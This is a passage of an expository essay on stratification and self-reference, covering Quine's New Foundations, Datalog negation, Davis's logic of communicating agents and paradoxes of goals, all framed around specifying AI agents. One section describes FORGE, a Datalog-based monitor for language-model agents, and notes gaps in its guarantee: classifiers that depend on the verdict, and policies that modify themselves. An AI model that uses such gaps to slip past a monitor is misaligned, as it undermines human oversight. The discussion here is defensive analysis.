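Willard Van Orman Quine proposed the best-known system of this kind, New Foundations (NF), in 1937. He started from a simple type theory in which type 0 contains individuals, type 1 contains sets of individuals, type 2 contains sets of those sets, and so on. The axioms are the same at every type, so raising every type in a proof by one gives another proof. As a result, every type from some level up has its own number 3 and its own set of everything one type below. Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, compares this world to a hall of mirrors. Quine obtained NF by keeping the axioms of this theory and removing the types.

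NF has two principles. By *extensionality*, sets with the same members are the same set. By *stratified comprehension*, every stratified condition φ(x) has a set whose members are exactly the things that satisfy it. A condition is stratified if one can give each variable a whole number such that

- wherever "x = y" occurs, x and y have the same number;
- wherever "x ∈ y" occurs, the number of y is one higher than the number of x.

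The condition "x is not a member of x" fails the test because the number assigned to x would have to be one higher than itself, so no axiom provides Russell's set. The condition "x equals x" passes with any number and therefore defines a set V. V contains everything, including itself, because everything equals itself.

The test also excludes "x is a member of x", even though it contains no negation. For any given set S, "x is not a member of S" is stratified, so every set has a complement. If the sets that belong to themselves formed a set, its complement would be Russell's set.

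If "b is a member of a" is read as "a assists b", unrestricted comprehension becomes the contradictory axiom of the helper platform. That axiom is consistent when limited to stratified conditions, by a proof described below. The platform then has a helper who assists everybody, including itself, a helper who assists nobody, and, for every agent a, a helper who assists exactly those whom a does not. Zermelo's restriction, by contrast, ruled out a helper for everybody. The condition "b exchanges assistance with nobody", which led to a contradiction without mentioning self-assistance, also fails the stratification test. It says that no c both assists b and is assisted by b, so b would have to be one higher than c, and c one higher than b.

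The test limits how one may define a set, but not which facts may hold of it. For any agents a and c, "b equals c, or a assists b" is stratified, so some agent assists c and all of a's clients. Since c may be a itself, some agent assists a and all of a's clients, even though the condition fails the test if one writes a in both places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine’s New Foundations* uses the term "weakly stratified" for conditions that pass if a given object, such as a, may have different numbers in different places. The variable for the set's members and every quantified variable must each still have a single number.

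Mirimanoff's paradox of the well-founded sets, which is related to the plan to choose a plan, does not arise in NF for a similar reason. A condition that defines the well-founded sets has to mention endless sequences in which each entry is a member of the one before. The entries of a sequence are all values of one function, so they must have the same number. But because each entry is a member of the one before, its number must also be one lower. The condition therefore can't be stratified, and no axiom of NF collects the well-founded sets into a set.

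Holmes advises against seeing stratification as an account of what makes a set legitimate, because finitely many instances of stratified comprehension imply all the others, and one can state those few without mentioning types or numbers.

### What happens to Cantor's theorem

Cantor's theorem seems to rule out a set of everything, because V would have more subsets than members, yet all those subsets are members of V. The proof takes a function f from a set X to the subsets of X and forms the diagonal set

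D = {x ∈ X : x ∉ f(x)}.

In NF a function is a set of ordered pairs, and the two parts of a pair have the same number under Quine's definition of pairs and the other usual ones. Since x and f(x) form a pair in f, they must have the same number, but "x ∉ f(x)" requires the number of f(x) to be one higher than that of x. The condition is therefore unstratified and cannot be used to define D, so the proof fails.

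A weaker comparison survives. Let f assign a subset of X to each *singleton* {x}, the set whose only member is x, and let

D = {x ∈ X : x ∉ f({x})}.

If x has number 0, then {x} and f({x}) both have number 1, so D exists. Cantor's argument then shows that f does not assign D to any singleton, so X has more subsets than singletons.

Applied to V, the weaker theorem implies that there are more objects than singletons, because everything in NF is a set. Yet every object has exactly one singleton, and no two objects share one. This is possible because the matching that pairs each x with {x} is not a set. Its pairs would need x and {x} to have the same number. If the matching were a set, combining it with the weaker theorem would give Cantor's original theorem, and V would be contradictory.

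This means the earlier result that there are always more goals than agents can fail. If every set is an agent, and each agent's goal is to serve its own members, every goal has a holder. The agents outside their own goals do not form a set, so they do not make up a goal that lacks a holder.

### The price of a set of everything

A function that is not a set can still appear in a formula, as "the singleton of x" does, but one cannot quantify over it or apply a theorem about all functions to it. A specification that assigns every agent its own one-member team may depend on such a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternative Axiomatic Set Theories* notes that the sets and functions of the theory do not form a cartesian closed category, the setting of Lawvere's theorem. This means that one cannot always turn a function of two arguments into a function that takes one argument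 and returns a function of the other, a routine step in programming. Induction also applies only to conditions that define sets, so a proof that an agent stays within a limit at every step needs a stratified statement of the limit.

These losses disappear for sets on which the function from x to {x} exists. Every set with a definite finite number of members has this function, so a specification of five agents loses nothing. For the set of natural numbers, one has to assume that the function exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption implies that NF is consistent, so if NF is consistent, it cannot prove the assumption, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

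NF also refutes the axiom of choice, by which one can pick a member from each of any collection of nonempty sets at once. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that no ordering of all objects in NF gives every nonempty set a first member, although choice would imply that such an ordering exists. It follows that there are infinitely many objects, which simple type theory has to assume. All the known failures of choice involve enormous sets such as V, and the forms of choice that ordinary analysis needs may well be compatible with NF. Still, an author cannot use the full axiom to select one plan from every set of plans.

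### Is New Foundations consistent?

Erasing the types doesn't obviously preserve consistency. In the two-agent model of simple type theory, "there are exactly two objects" is true of type 0 and false of type 1, which has four. Without types, the sentence can have only one truth value. Specker showed that NF is consistent if and only if the typed theory stays consistent when φ ↔ φ⁺ is added for every sentence φ, where φ⁺ is φ with every type raised by one.

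Ronald Jensen found a way to do this in 1969 (some references give 1968) for a slightly different theory, NFU, which allows *urelements*, objects that have no members but are not the empty set. Allowing urelements loses little for the helper platform, where it means that two different agents can both assist nobody.

Jensen's proof uses a sequence of collections X₀, X₁, X₂, ..., each large enough to hold a representative for every subset of any earlier one. The objects left over serve as urelements. The types need not be consecutive collections, so types 0, 1 and 2 could be X₀, X₃ and X₇. Now take k sentences that together use n types. Any choice of n collections makes each sentence true or false, which gives at most 2ᵏ outcomes. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite subsequence of the collections from which every choice of n gives the same outcome. If the types come from this subsequence,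 raising them all by one does not change the truth value of any of the k sentences. This works for any finite list of sentences, and a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the added axioms, so no such proof exists. Specker's theorem also holds with urelements, and it then gives the consistency of NFU.

NFU has lower consistency strength than ordinary arithmetic. With the axioms of infinity and choice added, it is as strong as simple type theory with those axioms, so an author who trusts that typed theory has little reason to distrust its stratified counterpart. NFU also includes all of stratified comprehension, so Jensen's consistency proof covers the helper platform.

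NF itself, where agents with the same clients would have to be the same agent, took much longer to prove consistent. Without urelements, X₇ would have to match the subsets of X₃ exactly and also those of X₆. Holmes formulated a theory with this requirement, *tangled type theory*, and proved in 1995 that it is consistent if and only if NF is. Its models are hard to build because two different sets must have different members in every lower type.

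Holmes had claimed a proof since 2010 and posted a version in March 2015, but other mathematicians found it hard to check. The encyclopedia's entry on NF, revised in 2018, still described the proof as unconfirmed and under review. Sky Wilshaw then rebuilt the difficult part in Lean. Wilshaw's *New Foundations is consistent* (April 2024) describes the formal proof and states the result as consistency relative to ZFC, the standard set theory with choice. According to the project's page, Lean Reservoir's *New Foundations is consistent*, Lean verified the construction of a model of tangled type theory, and the step from there to NF is Holmes's older theorem, which was proved on paper.

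Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intends, so Holmes compared the Lean statements with the mathematics and reports in *Overview of Randall Holmes's Home Page* that they match. The May 2025 version of that page still described the submission of the joint paper as work in progress. Holmes (2026), in a March talk titled *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine's set theory New Foundations*, again presents the proof as recently completed and verified in Lean. The evidence is strong even without a journal's approval, because Lean has checked the part that human readers had been unable to verify. Holmes nevertheless thinks the result has little bearing on the philosophical questions about sets, which NFU already addressed just as well.

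Neither consistency proof covers axioms added later. For example, the stratified platform has a helper that assists everybody, including itself, so adding the axiom "no agent assists itself" produces a contradiction. Quine made a subtler mistake in 1940. He extended NF with classes, which are collections that need not be sets, and let conditions that quantify over classes define sets. Barkley Rosser derived Burali-Forti's paradox from the extension in 1942, and Quine later adopted a repair by Hao Wang.

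### Strata in rule languages

Many specifications of agents consist of rules that a program evaluates. Datalog, a rule language from database research, uses a different stratification test, which concerns negation instead of membership. A Datalog rule has a head, then the sign ":-", then a list of conditions, and the program derives the head whenever all the conditions hold. Facts that it cannot derive count as false, and "not" in front of a condition means that the condition is false in this sense. Consider an agent r with one rule for approving others:

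```
Approves(r, X) :- Agent(X), not Approves(X, X).
```

That is, r approves X if X does not approve X. In classical logic, this is consistent. Setting X = r gives "r approves itself if it does not", which implies that r approves itself. The contradiction comes from treating underivable facts as false. If no other rule or fact gives r's approvals, r approves itself only if this rule derives that approval, so r approves itself if and only if it does not.

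A set of rules is stratified if one can give every predicate a number, its stratum, such that in each rule

- the stratum of the head is at least that of every predicate in a condition without "not";
- the stratum of the head is higher than that of every predicate in a condition with "not".

Here each predicate has a number that stays fixed throughout the program, whereas NF allows a new numbering for every condition. (Theories of truth and knowledge, covered in a later section, also number predicates.) Evaluation starts with the lowest stratum and finishes each one before moving to the next, so a negated condition is checked only after the facts it depends on are final. Recursion without negation is harmless because deriving more facts never undoes an earlier derivation.

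The rule for r fails, because the stratum of Approves would have to be higher than itself. To repair it, one can record self-approval in a separate predicate of a lower stratum:

```
Approves(r, X) :- Agent(X), not SelfApproves(X).
```

Suppose the agents are p, q and r, and only p is recorded as having approved itself. SelfApproves has stratum 0 and Approves has stratum 1, so the program first settles that q and r have not approved themselves and then derives that r approves both of them. As a result, r approves itself, although SelfApproves does not hold of r. Adding the rule "SelfApproves(X) :- Approves(X, X)" would reconnect the two predicates but make the program unstratified again. The repair is sound only if SelfApproves refers to something already settled, such as the agent having signed off its own work before r began its review.

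The test also rejects some useful rules. Suppose that an objection is overruled if some objection to it is not overruled:

```
Overruled(X) :- ObjectsTo(Y, X), not Overruled(Y).
```

If c objects to b and b objects to a, then c stands, so b is overruled and a stands. The result is unique whenever every chain of objections ends. The rule is still unstratified, because Overruled depends on its own negation.

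### Rules without strata

Two other ways of interpreting negation apply to every program. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced *stable models* in 1988. One guesses which facts are true, deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the guess makes false, and drops the "not" conditions from the other rules. The guess is a stable model if the resulting rules derive exactly the guessed facts.

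The program consisting of the unrepaired rule for r, the same three agents and the fact that p approves itself has no stable model. If we guess that r approves itself, we must delete the rule's instance for r, and nothing else derives the approval. If we guess that r does not approve itself, that instance derives that it does. Without a stable model, the program gives no usable answer even about q, whom r should approve, so the effect is as widespread as that of a contradiction in classical logic. Other programs have several stable models. With the rules "allow an action if it is not denied" and "deny an action if it is not allowed", one stable model allows the action and another denies it.

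The *well-founded semantics* of Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf uses a third truth value, "undefined", and gives every program exactly one result. In our example, r approves q and does not approve p, and only r's approval of itself is undefined. Both this semantics and stable models give the expected answer for the three objections.

The third value works here because "not" leaves "undefined" unchanged and so has a fixed point. The earlier diagonal argument against a third value needed an operation that turns both "false" and the third value into "true", which the rules cannot express. But a surrounding program might add such an operation, for example by treating every undefined approval as a refusal and feeding the refusals back in as facts.

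A monitor that must permit or block an action needs a single definite answer, which makes stratified negation attractive despite the rules it rejects. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog with stratified negation as the policy language of FORGE, a monitor for agents built on language models. One of their sample rules denies an action that calls a protected interface without approval:

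```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

HasApproval belongs in a lower stratum than Deny, so FORGE determines who has approved what before it derives any denials. Evaluation on any finite set of facts ends with a unique result, in time polynomial in the number of facts. A policy may still derive both Allow and Deny for the same action, in which case FORGE blocks the action. Since Allow and Deny are just two predicates, nothing else follows from the conflict.

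The numbering covers only dependencies that the rules state. Palumbo and colleagues let rules call outside functions, such as classifiers, and a function that depended on the policy's own verdict would bring back a circular dependency that the test cannot detect. They also exclude from their guarantee any policy that authorizes actions that modify it.

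## A sorted theory of communicating agents that was still contradictory

The helper axiom is contradictory even though every line of it is well typed. It is an invented example, but a similar problem arose in a theory developed in earnest. *Knowledge and Communication* (Davis 2005) presents a theory of what agents can tell one another, and discusses two natural axioms that Davis had to reject because they contradict the rest of the theory.

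In this theory, Alice can tell Bob that all her children are asleep, or that she doesn't know whether he locked the door. She can also tell him that he has never told her anything she didn't already know, which is a message about all of Bob's messages to her. If Bob has just confessed to cheating on Alice and she gives him this reply, the axioms imply that Bob now knows that she knew about the cheating before he confessed.

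### Situations, fluents and messages

Davis uses a sorted first-order logic, in which each variable ranges over one sort of individual. The main sorts are agents, situations, clock times, actions and fluents. A situation is a state of the whole world at one moment. A fluent is a property that a situation may have, such as "it is raining". The formula holds(s, q) means that the fluent q holds in the situation s. holds(q, q) is not a formula, because the first argument must be a situation.

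Time branches in this theory. If Alice can either phone Bob or go to bed, one branch leads from the present situation to situations where she has phoned, and another to situations where she has gone to bed. An action is feasible in a situation if it occurs from that situation to some later one. The theory represents everything that can happen but does not single out one branch as what will happen.

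Davis represents knowledge by relating each situation s to the situations that an agent can't rule out in s. The agent knows q in s if q holds in all of them. Agents also remember what they knew.

Informing someone of a fluent is an action. If agent a can communicate with agent b at all in situation s, then a can inform b of q if and only if a knows in s that q holds. Agents therefore never lie, and they can say anything they know. When the message is complete, b knows that a has sent it, and hence that q held when a began to speak. The rule for when a can inform b is also an existence axiom, because a feasible action leads to a later situation, so the rule guarantees a later situation for each fluent that a knows to hold.

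Agents can talk only about fluents that exist, so Davis adds a comprehension axiom. For every condition α(s) that the language can state about a situation,

∃q ∀s (holds(s, q) ↔ α(s)).

The condition may mention particular agents, objects and other fluents. So if q₁ is a fluent, there are also fluents for "q₁ does not hold" and "Alice knows that q₁ holds". As with sets, the condition may not mention q, the fluent it defines, because the condition "q does not hold in s" would immediately give a contradiction.

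This restriction is missing from the first published version of the theory, *A First-Order Theory of Communicating First-Order Formulas* (Davis 2004), and from the October 2004 draft of *Knowledge and Communication*. An anonymous reviewer noticed the omission. Both versions announce a consistency proof, which must have been for the axiom Davis intended, because the axiom he wrote is contradictory. The sorts do not prevent the contradiction, since ¬holds(s, q) is a well-sorted formula.

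With the restriction in place, comprehension alone does not produce a contradiction, because the sorts separate fluents from situations, just as simple types separate policies from agents.

### Two axioms marked WRONG

Since several actions can occur at once, the theory must also state which of them can occur separately. A speaker who knows q should be able to say q and nothing else. Davis considers two axioms for this:

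- WRONG.1: if a can inform b of q in s, there is a later situation s′ such that informing b of q is all that a does from s to s′.
- WRONG.2: two actions of informing are the same only if they have the same speaker, the same hearer and the same fluent.

Davis chose the labels himself to stop people who skim the paper for axioms from using these two. Together, the axioms imply that each message that a can send b in s leads to a different later situation, which a reaches by sending only that message.

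The printed formula for WRONG.1 mistakenly equates a whole action, including its agent, with an action description, which leaves the agent out. These belong to different sorts, so a sort checker would reject the printed formula but accept the corrected version, which contradicts the theory.

A counting argument shows why. Suppose there are n situations, including s, and for every set of situations there is a fluent that holds in exactly those situations. Half of the 2ⁿ sets contain s, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ different fluents hold in s. A speaker who knows that the situation is s knows that all of these fluents hold and can assert any of them. Each assertion must lead to a different later situation, but there are only n − 1 situations besides s, which is always fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹.

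Suppose n = 3, with situations s, t and u. Four fluents hold in s, those for {s}, {s, t}, {s, u} and {s, t, u}, but at most two situations, t and u, come later than s. Adding two more situations allows four later ones, but with five situations in total, 16 fluents hold in s. Sixteen later situations require 17 in total, and then 65,536 fluents hold in s. Davis describes the same runaway growth, in which new situations create new sets of situations, which require new messages and therefore more situations.

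The counting argument is only a heuristic for the real theory. If there are infinitely many situations, the argument has to follow Cantor's theorem instead of counting. Comprehension also provides fluents only for conditions that the language can state, not for every set. Davis concedes that the argument is loose and relies instead on a paradox that needs only one fluent, which the language can define.

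### The "misled" paradox

Suppose that it is raining in situation s₀ and agent a tells agent b so, but the rain stops while a is speaking. The message was true in s₀, as it had to be, but it is false in s₁, where a finishes. Davis calls such a message *immediately obsolete* and says that a has *misled* b in s₁. He doesn't mean that b has any false beliefs. In general, a has misled b in a situation s if a has just finished informing b of some fluent that does not hold in s. This is a condition on situations, so comprehension provides a fluent m for it.

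If a knows in s₁ that the rain has stopped, the WRONG axioms lead to a contradiction:

1. In s₁, a knows what it has just told b and knows that this is no longer true. So a knows that m holds.
2. Agents can say anything they know, so a can inform b of m. By the WRONG axioms, a can do so without sending any other message on the way from s₁ to some later situation s₂.
3. Suppose that m holds in s₂. Then a has just finished a message that is false in s₂. The only message a has just finished is m, so m does not hold in s₂.
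4. Therefore m does not hold in s₂. But then a has just finished a message that is false there, namely m. So m does hold in s₂.

The third step rests on the assumption that no message begun before s₁ also ends in s₂, which is true if every message lasts one clock tick.

The fluent m is another instance of Cantor's diagonal set. Under the WRONG axioms, each situation at the end of a message from a to b comes from a single fluent, the one that a has just asserted. The fluent m holds in exactly those situations that lie outside their own fluent. In the earlier example, the agents outside their own goals formed a goal that no agent could have. Here, a can assert m, and the resulting situation would lie outside m if and only if it lay inside m. The rain is needed only to make m true in the first place, because an agent cannot assert what it does not know.

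### Counting equivalent messages as one

Davis repairs the theory by no longer treating every message as a separate action. We seldom need to distinguish actions that have the same consequences. For example, someone who cares only about which towers of blocks get built can ignore the path a hand takes to move each block. For messages, the consequence that matters is the *shared knowledge* that speaker and hearer have afterwards. They have shared knowledge of something if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

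Under the new axiom, a speaker a who informs b of q₁ also informs b of q₂ over the same interval if and only if a and b had shared knowledge at the start of the interval that q₁ and q₂ are equivalent. In Davis's example, Jack tells Jane that George Bush is at the White House. If they share the knowledge that Bush is the President and that the White House is 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue, Jack has thereby told her that the President is at 1600 Pennsylvania Avenue.

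The derivation now fails at its third step, because m is no longer the only message that ends in s₂. In Davis's model, agents always have shared knowledge of the time. So if a tells b at noon that it is raining, a also tells b that it is raining *and the time is noon*. This second message is false as soon as the time changes. Every message comes with a second one like this, so m holds after anything that a tells b, including in s₂.

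Redefining m to hold only if *all* the messages that have just ended are false does not restore the paradox. At noon, "it is raining" is also equivalent to "it is raining or the time is not noon", which is true as soon as noon has passed. Under the new definition, m never holds after a message, and a never has a chance to assert it.

The repair works because the theory describes the content that agents communicate but not the words they use. If messages were strings of characters, a speaker would again have uttered one particular string, even if other strings were equivalent to it. Davis thinks the "misled" paradox may well return in such a theory, though he expects the theory to have worse problems.

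His second repair keeps both WRONG axioms but weakens comprehension so that each fluent concerns a single clock time. For every time t and condition α, there is then a fluent that holds in exactly the situations at time t that satisfy α. If, at 12:01, a asserts the fluent "a has misled b and the time is 12:01", that fluent is false at 12:02 whatever else happens. So a has misled b at 12:02, but this is a different fluent from the one a asserted, and no contradiction follows.

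Davis can keep either comprehension or the WRONG axioms if he weakens the other, which shows that the contradiction came from combining them. Comprehension provides a fluent for every condition on situations, and the WRONG axioms provide a situation for every fluent that a speaker knows. All of these axioms are well sorted. The sorts keep situations and fluents apart, but they don't prevent an author from adding axioms that map each to the other.

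The agents whose definition Lean rejected had the same fault. But Lean would accept the WRONG axioms alongside comprehension without a warning, just as it accepts the helper axiom.

### What the consistency proof covers

Davis proves the repaired theory consistent by constructing models. The theorem covers his axioms together with any "acceptable" physical theory, a description of the world that doesn't mention what agents know or say. It may state who can talk to whom and how long talking takes. It must have a model in which the clock times are the positive integers, and it must allow unlimited physically identical copies of any act of communication, because different messages need different branches. (A further technical condition restricts relations between situations on separate branches, and Davis suspects that the theorem holds without it.)

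The construction proceeds one tick at a time:

1. Start with the situations at the first moment, and decide which of them each agent can tell apart.
2. For each situation s at the current tick, and each speaker a who can talk to a hearer b there, form two sets. L contains the situations that a cannot rule out. U contains those that the shared knowledge of a and b leaves open, and it includes L.
3. For each set that includes L and lies within U, add a situation at the next tick, in which a has just told b that the actual situation was in that set.
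4. Add the situations that result from other actions, work out what each agent knows in all the new situations, and repeat.

This time, the three situations in the earlier illustration all belong to the same tick. If a knows that s obtains and b cannot tell which of the three does, then L = {s} and U = {s, t, u}. There are still four messages to send, but the four situations they lead to belong to the next tick, so they do not have to be among the original three. These new situations do not add to the messages that a can send in s either, because fluents that agree on s, t and u count as the same message there.

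Davis defines fluents only after all the ticks, as sets of situations from the finished model. Comprehension then follows directly from Zermelo's axiom of separation. A condition may still quantify over all fluents, including the one it defines, and Davis compares this to defining 0 as the number that leaves every number unchanged when added to it. The model thus has something like levels, numbered by the clock, although the agents' language has no levels.

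The argument depends on time having a first moment and advancing in separate ticks. These assumptions also explain why agents always know the time. Suppose that in a situation at tick 3 an agent could not rule out being in one at tick 5. Then in the situation at tick 5 it could not rule out the one at tick 3 either. Since agents remember what they knew, each of the four situations before tick 5 would need a matching situation before tick 3, in the same order. This is impossible because only two situations come before tick 3.

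Davis conjectures that the theory is also consistent with continuous time, but he says he is far from a proof. The existing proof works for continuous time if agents can begin to speak only at whole-number times. Messages with unknown delays are harder because the theory requires speaker and hearer to know when a message starts and ends. Davis found no version of the repaired axiom for ordinary mail that he could prove safe.

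Consistency alone would be a weak result, because a theory whose agents were all omniscient might also be consistent, even though no agent could learn anything from a message. Davis's models are more varied, and a second theorem lets an author specify, within limits, what each agent initially knows and does not know.

### The unexpected hanging

A judge tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on one of the next 30 days, but that he will not know on the morning of the hanging that it is the day. The prisoner reasons that it can't be day 30, because if he were still alive that morning he would know. With day 30 excluded, day 29 is impossible for the same reason, and so on back to the first day. He concludes that the hanging cannot happen, but it happens on day 17, and he did not expect it.

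The announcement can be stated in Davis's language, so comprehension provides a fluent for it. Suppose the judge knows that this fluent holds. Then he can tell the prisoner, and the prisoner will know that it held when the judge began to speak. But the prisoner's own reasoning about the days proves that he cannot know this. So the judge doesn't know that the fluent holds either, which is odd, since he seems to know exactly what he is announcing.

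The explanation is that fluents can describe only what *can* happen. In English, the judge says that the prisoner will not know, given what the judge is now telling him. The formal version states that the prisoner will not know, whatever the judge says or does next. Suppose the executioner has irrevocable orders for day 17. If the judge knows only that the hanging will be by day 20, the formal announcement is true, but he can't be sure of it. For all he knows, he might tell the prisoner "by day 20" and the hanging might then be on day 20, when the prisoner would expect it. If the judge knows that the hanging will be by day 17, the announcement is false, because there is a branch on which he tells the prisoner this and the prisoner therefore knows on the morning of day 17.

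Davis does not offer this as a solution to the philosophical problem, and points out that it depends on the judge being free to say "by day 17". Suppose instead that the judge knows this but can only play a recording of "by day 30" or a recording of the announcement. The prisoner cannot come to know the announcement, so the judge cannot play it and can only play "by day 30". But then the prisoner will not know on the morning of day 17, so the announcement is true and the judge knows it. He can therefore play it after all, by the rule that agents can say what they know.

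This is a real contradiction. The consistency theorem does not rule it out, because the two recordings require changing that rule so that only two messages are possible. For his own theory, Davis answers "So what?", because the added axiom is at fault. He accepts that this answer would not be adequate for a theory of physical signals, because anyone could build such a machine.

### Requests and commitments

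The escape from the hanging paradox also requires that agents cannot talk about what *will* happen, including their own decisions. This seriously limits a theory of planning, where agents make promises and rely on those of others. Davis and Morgenstern (2005), in *A First-Order Theory of Communication and Multi-Agent Plans*, add requests and commitments, and with them a way to represent what agents will do. Full comprehension is then too strong, and Davis reports that they had to limit it to conditions that do not mention requests or commitments. He sees no way to avoid such a limit.

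Davis and Morgenstern build their model in layers. The first layer contains the situations and messages of Davis's model. A *simple plan* for an agent then consists of two sets of intervals between these situations: the intervals over which the agent has begun the plan and the intervals over which it succeeds. A *multi-agent plan* assigns a simple plan to every agent. The next layer adds requests for multi-agent plans and commitments to simple plans. *Complex plans* may refer to these requests and commitments, and the last layer adds commitments to complex plans.

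The order matters because plans are built from sets of situations, and each request for a plan leads to new situations. If plans could depend on all the new situations, there would be new plans to request, and the runaway growth would start again.

The layers exclude some ordinary conversations. A multi-agent plan cannot contain a request for a multi-agent plan, so a manager cannot ask a deputy to ask the staff to do something. Fluents belong to the first layer, so two situations that differ only in who has promised what satisfy the same fluents. As a result, nobody can inform Carol that Bob has promised to help.

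## Goals about goals in simple type theory

Davis needed full comprehension and two strong axioms about messages to derive a contradiction. Deriving one from assumptions about goals can take less, because simple type theory, though consistent by itself, contradicts several that seem too obvious to state.

Let a goal now be a proposition that an agent means to make true, such as "the parcel arrives by noon", instead of a set of agents as in the earlier examples. The goal is achieved if the proposition is true. In Church's theory propositions have type o, so a property of goals has type o → o. One such property is W, where W(p) means that a certain agent has the goal p. Quantifiers can range over propositions, which gives sentences about goals:

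- ∀p (W(p) → p): all of the agent's goals are achieved;
- ∀p (W(p) → ¬p): none of the agent's goals is achieved.

Both sentences have type o, so they can be goals too. A loyal deputy has a goal of the first kind about the manager's goals, and a saboteur has one of the second kind.

In the model with two agents, the type o contains only the two truth values, so there are only two goals, one achieved and one unachieved. An author who wants more goals has to drop the principle that propositions with the same truth value are identical. Dropping it leaves the typing and quantifier rules unchanged and cannot make a consistent theory contradictory.

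### Different properties, different goals

Suppose Alice and Bob both assign goals to a robot, and Alice has assigned one that Bob has not. "Every goal Alice assigned is achieved" and "every goal Bob assigned is achieved" then look like different goals. To state this in general, write E(G) for ∀p (G(p) → p), the goal that every goal with property G is achieved. The assumption is:

*If E(G) = E(H), then G and H hold of exactly the same goals.*

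Russell found in 1902 that an assumption of this kind leads to a contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox*, he published the argument in an appendix in 1903, and John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958. For goals it goes like this:

1. Let D(p) mean ∃G (p = E(G) ∧ ¬G(p)). So D holds of "every goal Alice assigned is achieved" if Alice did not assign that goal.
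2. Let d = E(D), the goal that every goal with property D is achieved.
3. Suppose that D does not hold of d. Then there is a property G, namely D, with d = E(G) and ¬G(d). By the definition of D, this means that D does hold of d. So D holds of d.
4. By the definition again, there is some property G with d = E(G) and ¬G(d).
5. Now E(G) = E(D), since both are d. By the assumption, G and D hold of the same goals.
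6. G does not hold of d, so neither does D. This contradicts step 3.

Every expression in the argument is well typed. G and D have type o → o, while p, d and E(G) have type o, and no expression is applied to itself. But E maps each property of goals to a goal, much as the function i mapped policies to agents in the discussion of Lean. The assumption would require a different goal for each set of goals, which Cantor's theorem rules out.

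Step 4 shows that some property G shares its goal with D yet differs from D, but it doesn't identify G. In *Closed Structure*, Fritz, Lederman and Uzquiano (2021) examine whether this gap helps believers in structured propositions, who hold that a proposition has parts corresponding to the parts of a sentence. Such believers might claim only that sentences *without free variables* express the same proposition exactly when their parts match. That claim is enough for an author who cares only about goals that someone can write down, and Fritz and colleagues prove that it is consistent with higher-order logic. But it becomes inconsistent if the language can also be used to talk about several propositions at once, as in "some propositions such that ...". The missing property can then be defined explicitly, using an argument modeled on Burali-Forti's paradox. Fritz and colleagues think that anyone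 who accepts quantification over propositions should accept this addition to the language.

### The agent that wants to fail

The second result doesn't need any assumption about when goals are identical. Arthur Prior published it in 1961, and it uses only propositional logic and *universal instantiation*, the rule that whatever holds of all propositions holds of any particular one. Write N for ∀p (W(p) → ¬p), the proposition that none of the agent's goals is achieved. Prior's theorem is

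W(N) → ∃p (W(p) ∧ p) ∧ ∃p (W(p) ∧ ¬p).

That is, an agent with the goal N has an achieved goal and an unachieved one:

1. Assume W(N), and suppose that N is true. Putting N for p in N itself gives W(N) → ¬N, so N is false. Therefore N is not true.
2. N is thus a goal that the agent has and does not achieve.
3. Since N is false, not all of the agent's goals are unachieved, so it has one that is achieved.
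4. The achieved goal is true and N is false, so they are different goals.

The model with only two propositions, one true and one false, shows how this works out:

| Goals of the agent | Truth value of N | Does the agent have N as a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| none | true | no |
| only the true one | false | no |
| only the false one | true | no |
| both | false | yes |

Like the barber argument, the theorem only rules something out. It becomes a contradiction when a specification guarantees that an agent may be given any single goal. An author might leave the agent's goals open, for instance, so that each user can add "its only goal is φ" with any sentence φ. Adding N makes the specification contradictory. Or the author might put the guarantee in an axiom, using ◇ for "it is possible that":

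∀p ◇∀q (W(q) ↔ q = p).

If Prior's theorem holds in every possible situation, this axiom is contradictory, because N is one of the values of p.

The theorem holds whatever W means. *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox* (Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano 2016) applies it to writing on a whiteboard at midnight. If someone writes that everything he writes there at midnight is false, he must also write something true there then, which should hardly be provable by logic alone.

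### Kaplan's possible thoughts

David Kaplan discussed the same axiom for thoughts: for any proposition, it is possible that someone thinks it and nothing else. He connected it with possible-world semantics, which treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The axiom then requires a different world for each set of worlds, one where the corresponding proposition is the only thought. This is impossible because, by Cantor's theorem, there are always more sets of worlds than worlds.

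David Lewis and others concluded that some propositions are unthinkable. Kaplan was willing to accept that the axiom is false, but not that logic alone refutes it, and he blamed the semantics. Bacon and colleagues point out that the number of worlds can't be the whole explanation. If we require only that anything else the person thinks has the same truth value as the given proposition, a single world can serve for many propositions, but Prior's argument still refutes this weaker axiom. The argument uses only one proposition, N, so adding worlds would not help.

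### Wanting to be badly off

Pruss (2009), in *The liar paradox and desire*, describes a similar case with ordinary desires. He thinks that a person whose only desire is to have no satisfied desires may be too odd to be possible, so he uses two people instead. Malefa's only desire is that none of Bonnie's desires be satisfied, and Bonnie's only desire is that all of Malefa's be satisfied. If Malefa's desire is satisfied, Bonnie's is not, and so Malefa's is not. If Malefa's desire is not satisfied, Bonnie's is, and so Malefa's is. Neither has a desire about her own desires, and Malefa's desire would cause no paradox if Bonnie only wanted rain. An author who assigns goals to several agents therefore can't establish consistency by checking each assignment separately.

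Another version concerns welfare. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, considers the theory that satisfied desires make a life go better and frustrated ones make it worse. A simpler specification might say that an agent with a single goal is well off if and only if the goal is achieved. If its single goal is to be badly off, it is well off if and only if it is not well off. Bradley reviews several defenses of such theories and finds that none fully succeeds.

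Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, replies that welfare should also depend on how *close* a desire is to being satisfied. Suppose welfare runs from −10 to 10 and an agent wants its welfare to be −10. Its welfare is 10 if it gets exactly that and −10 if it ends up at the opposite extreme, with values in between scaled linearly. If its welfare is w, it must also be −w, so it can only be 0. This reversal has a fixed point because welfare is a matter of degree, whereas negation has no fixed point on two truth values. But the reply doesn't help with an agent whose goal is that none of its goals be *fully* achieved, because a goal is either fully achieved or not.

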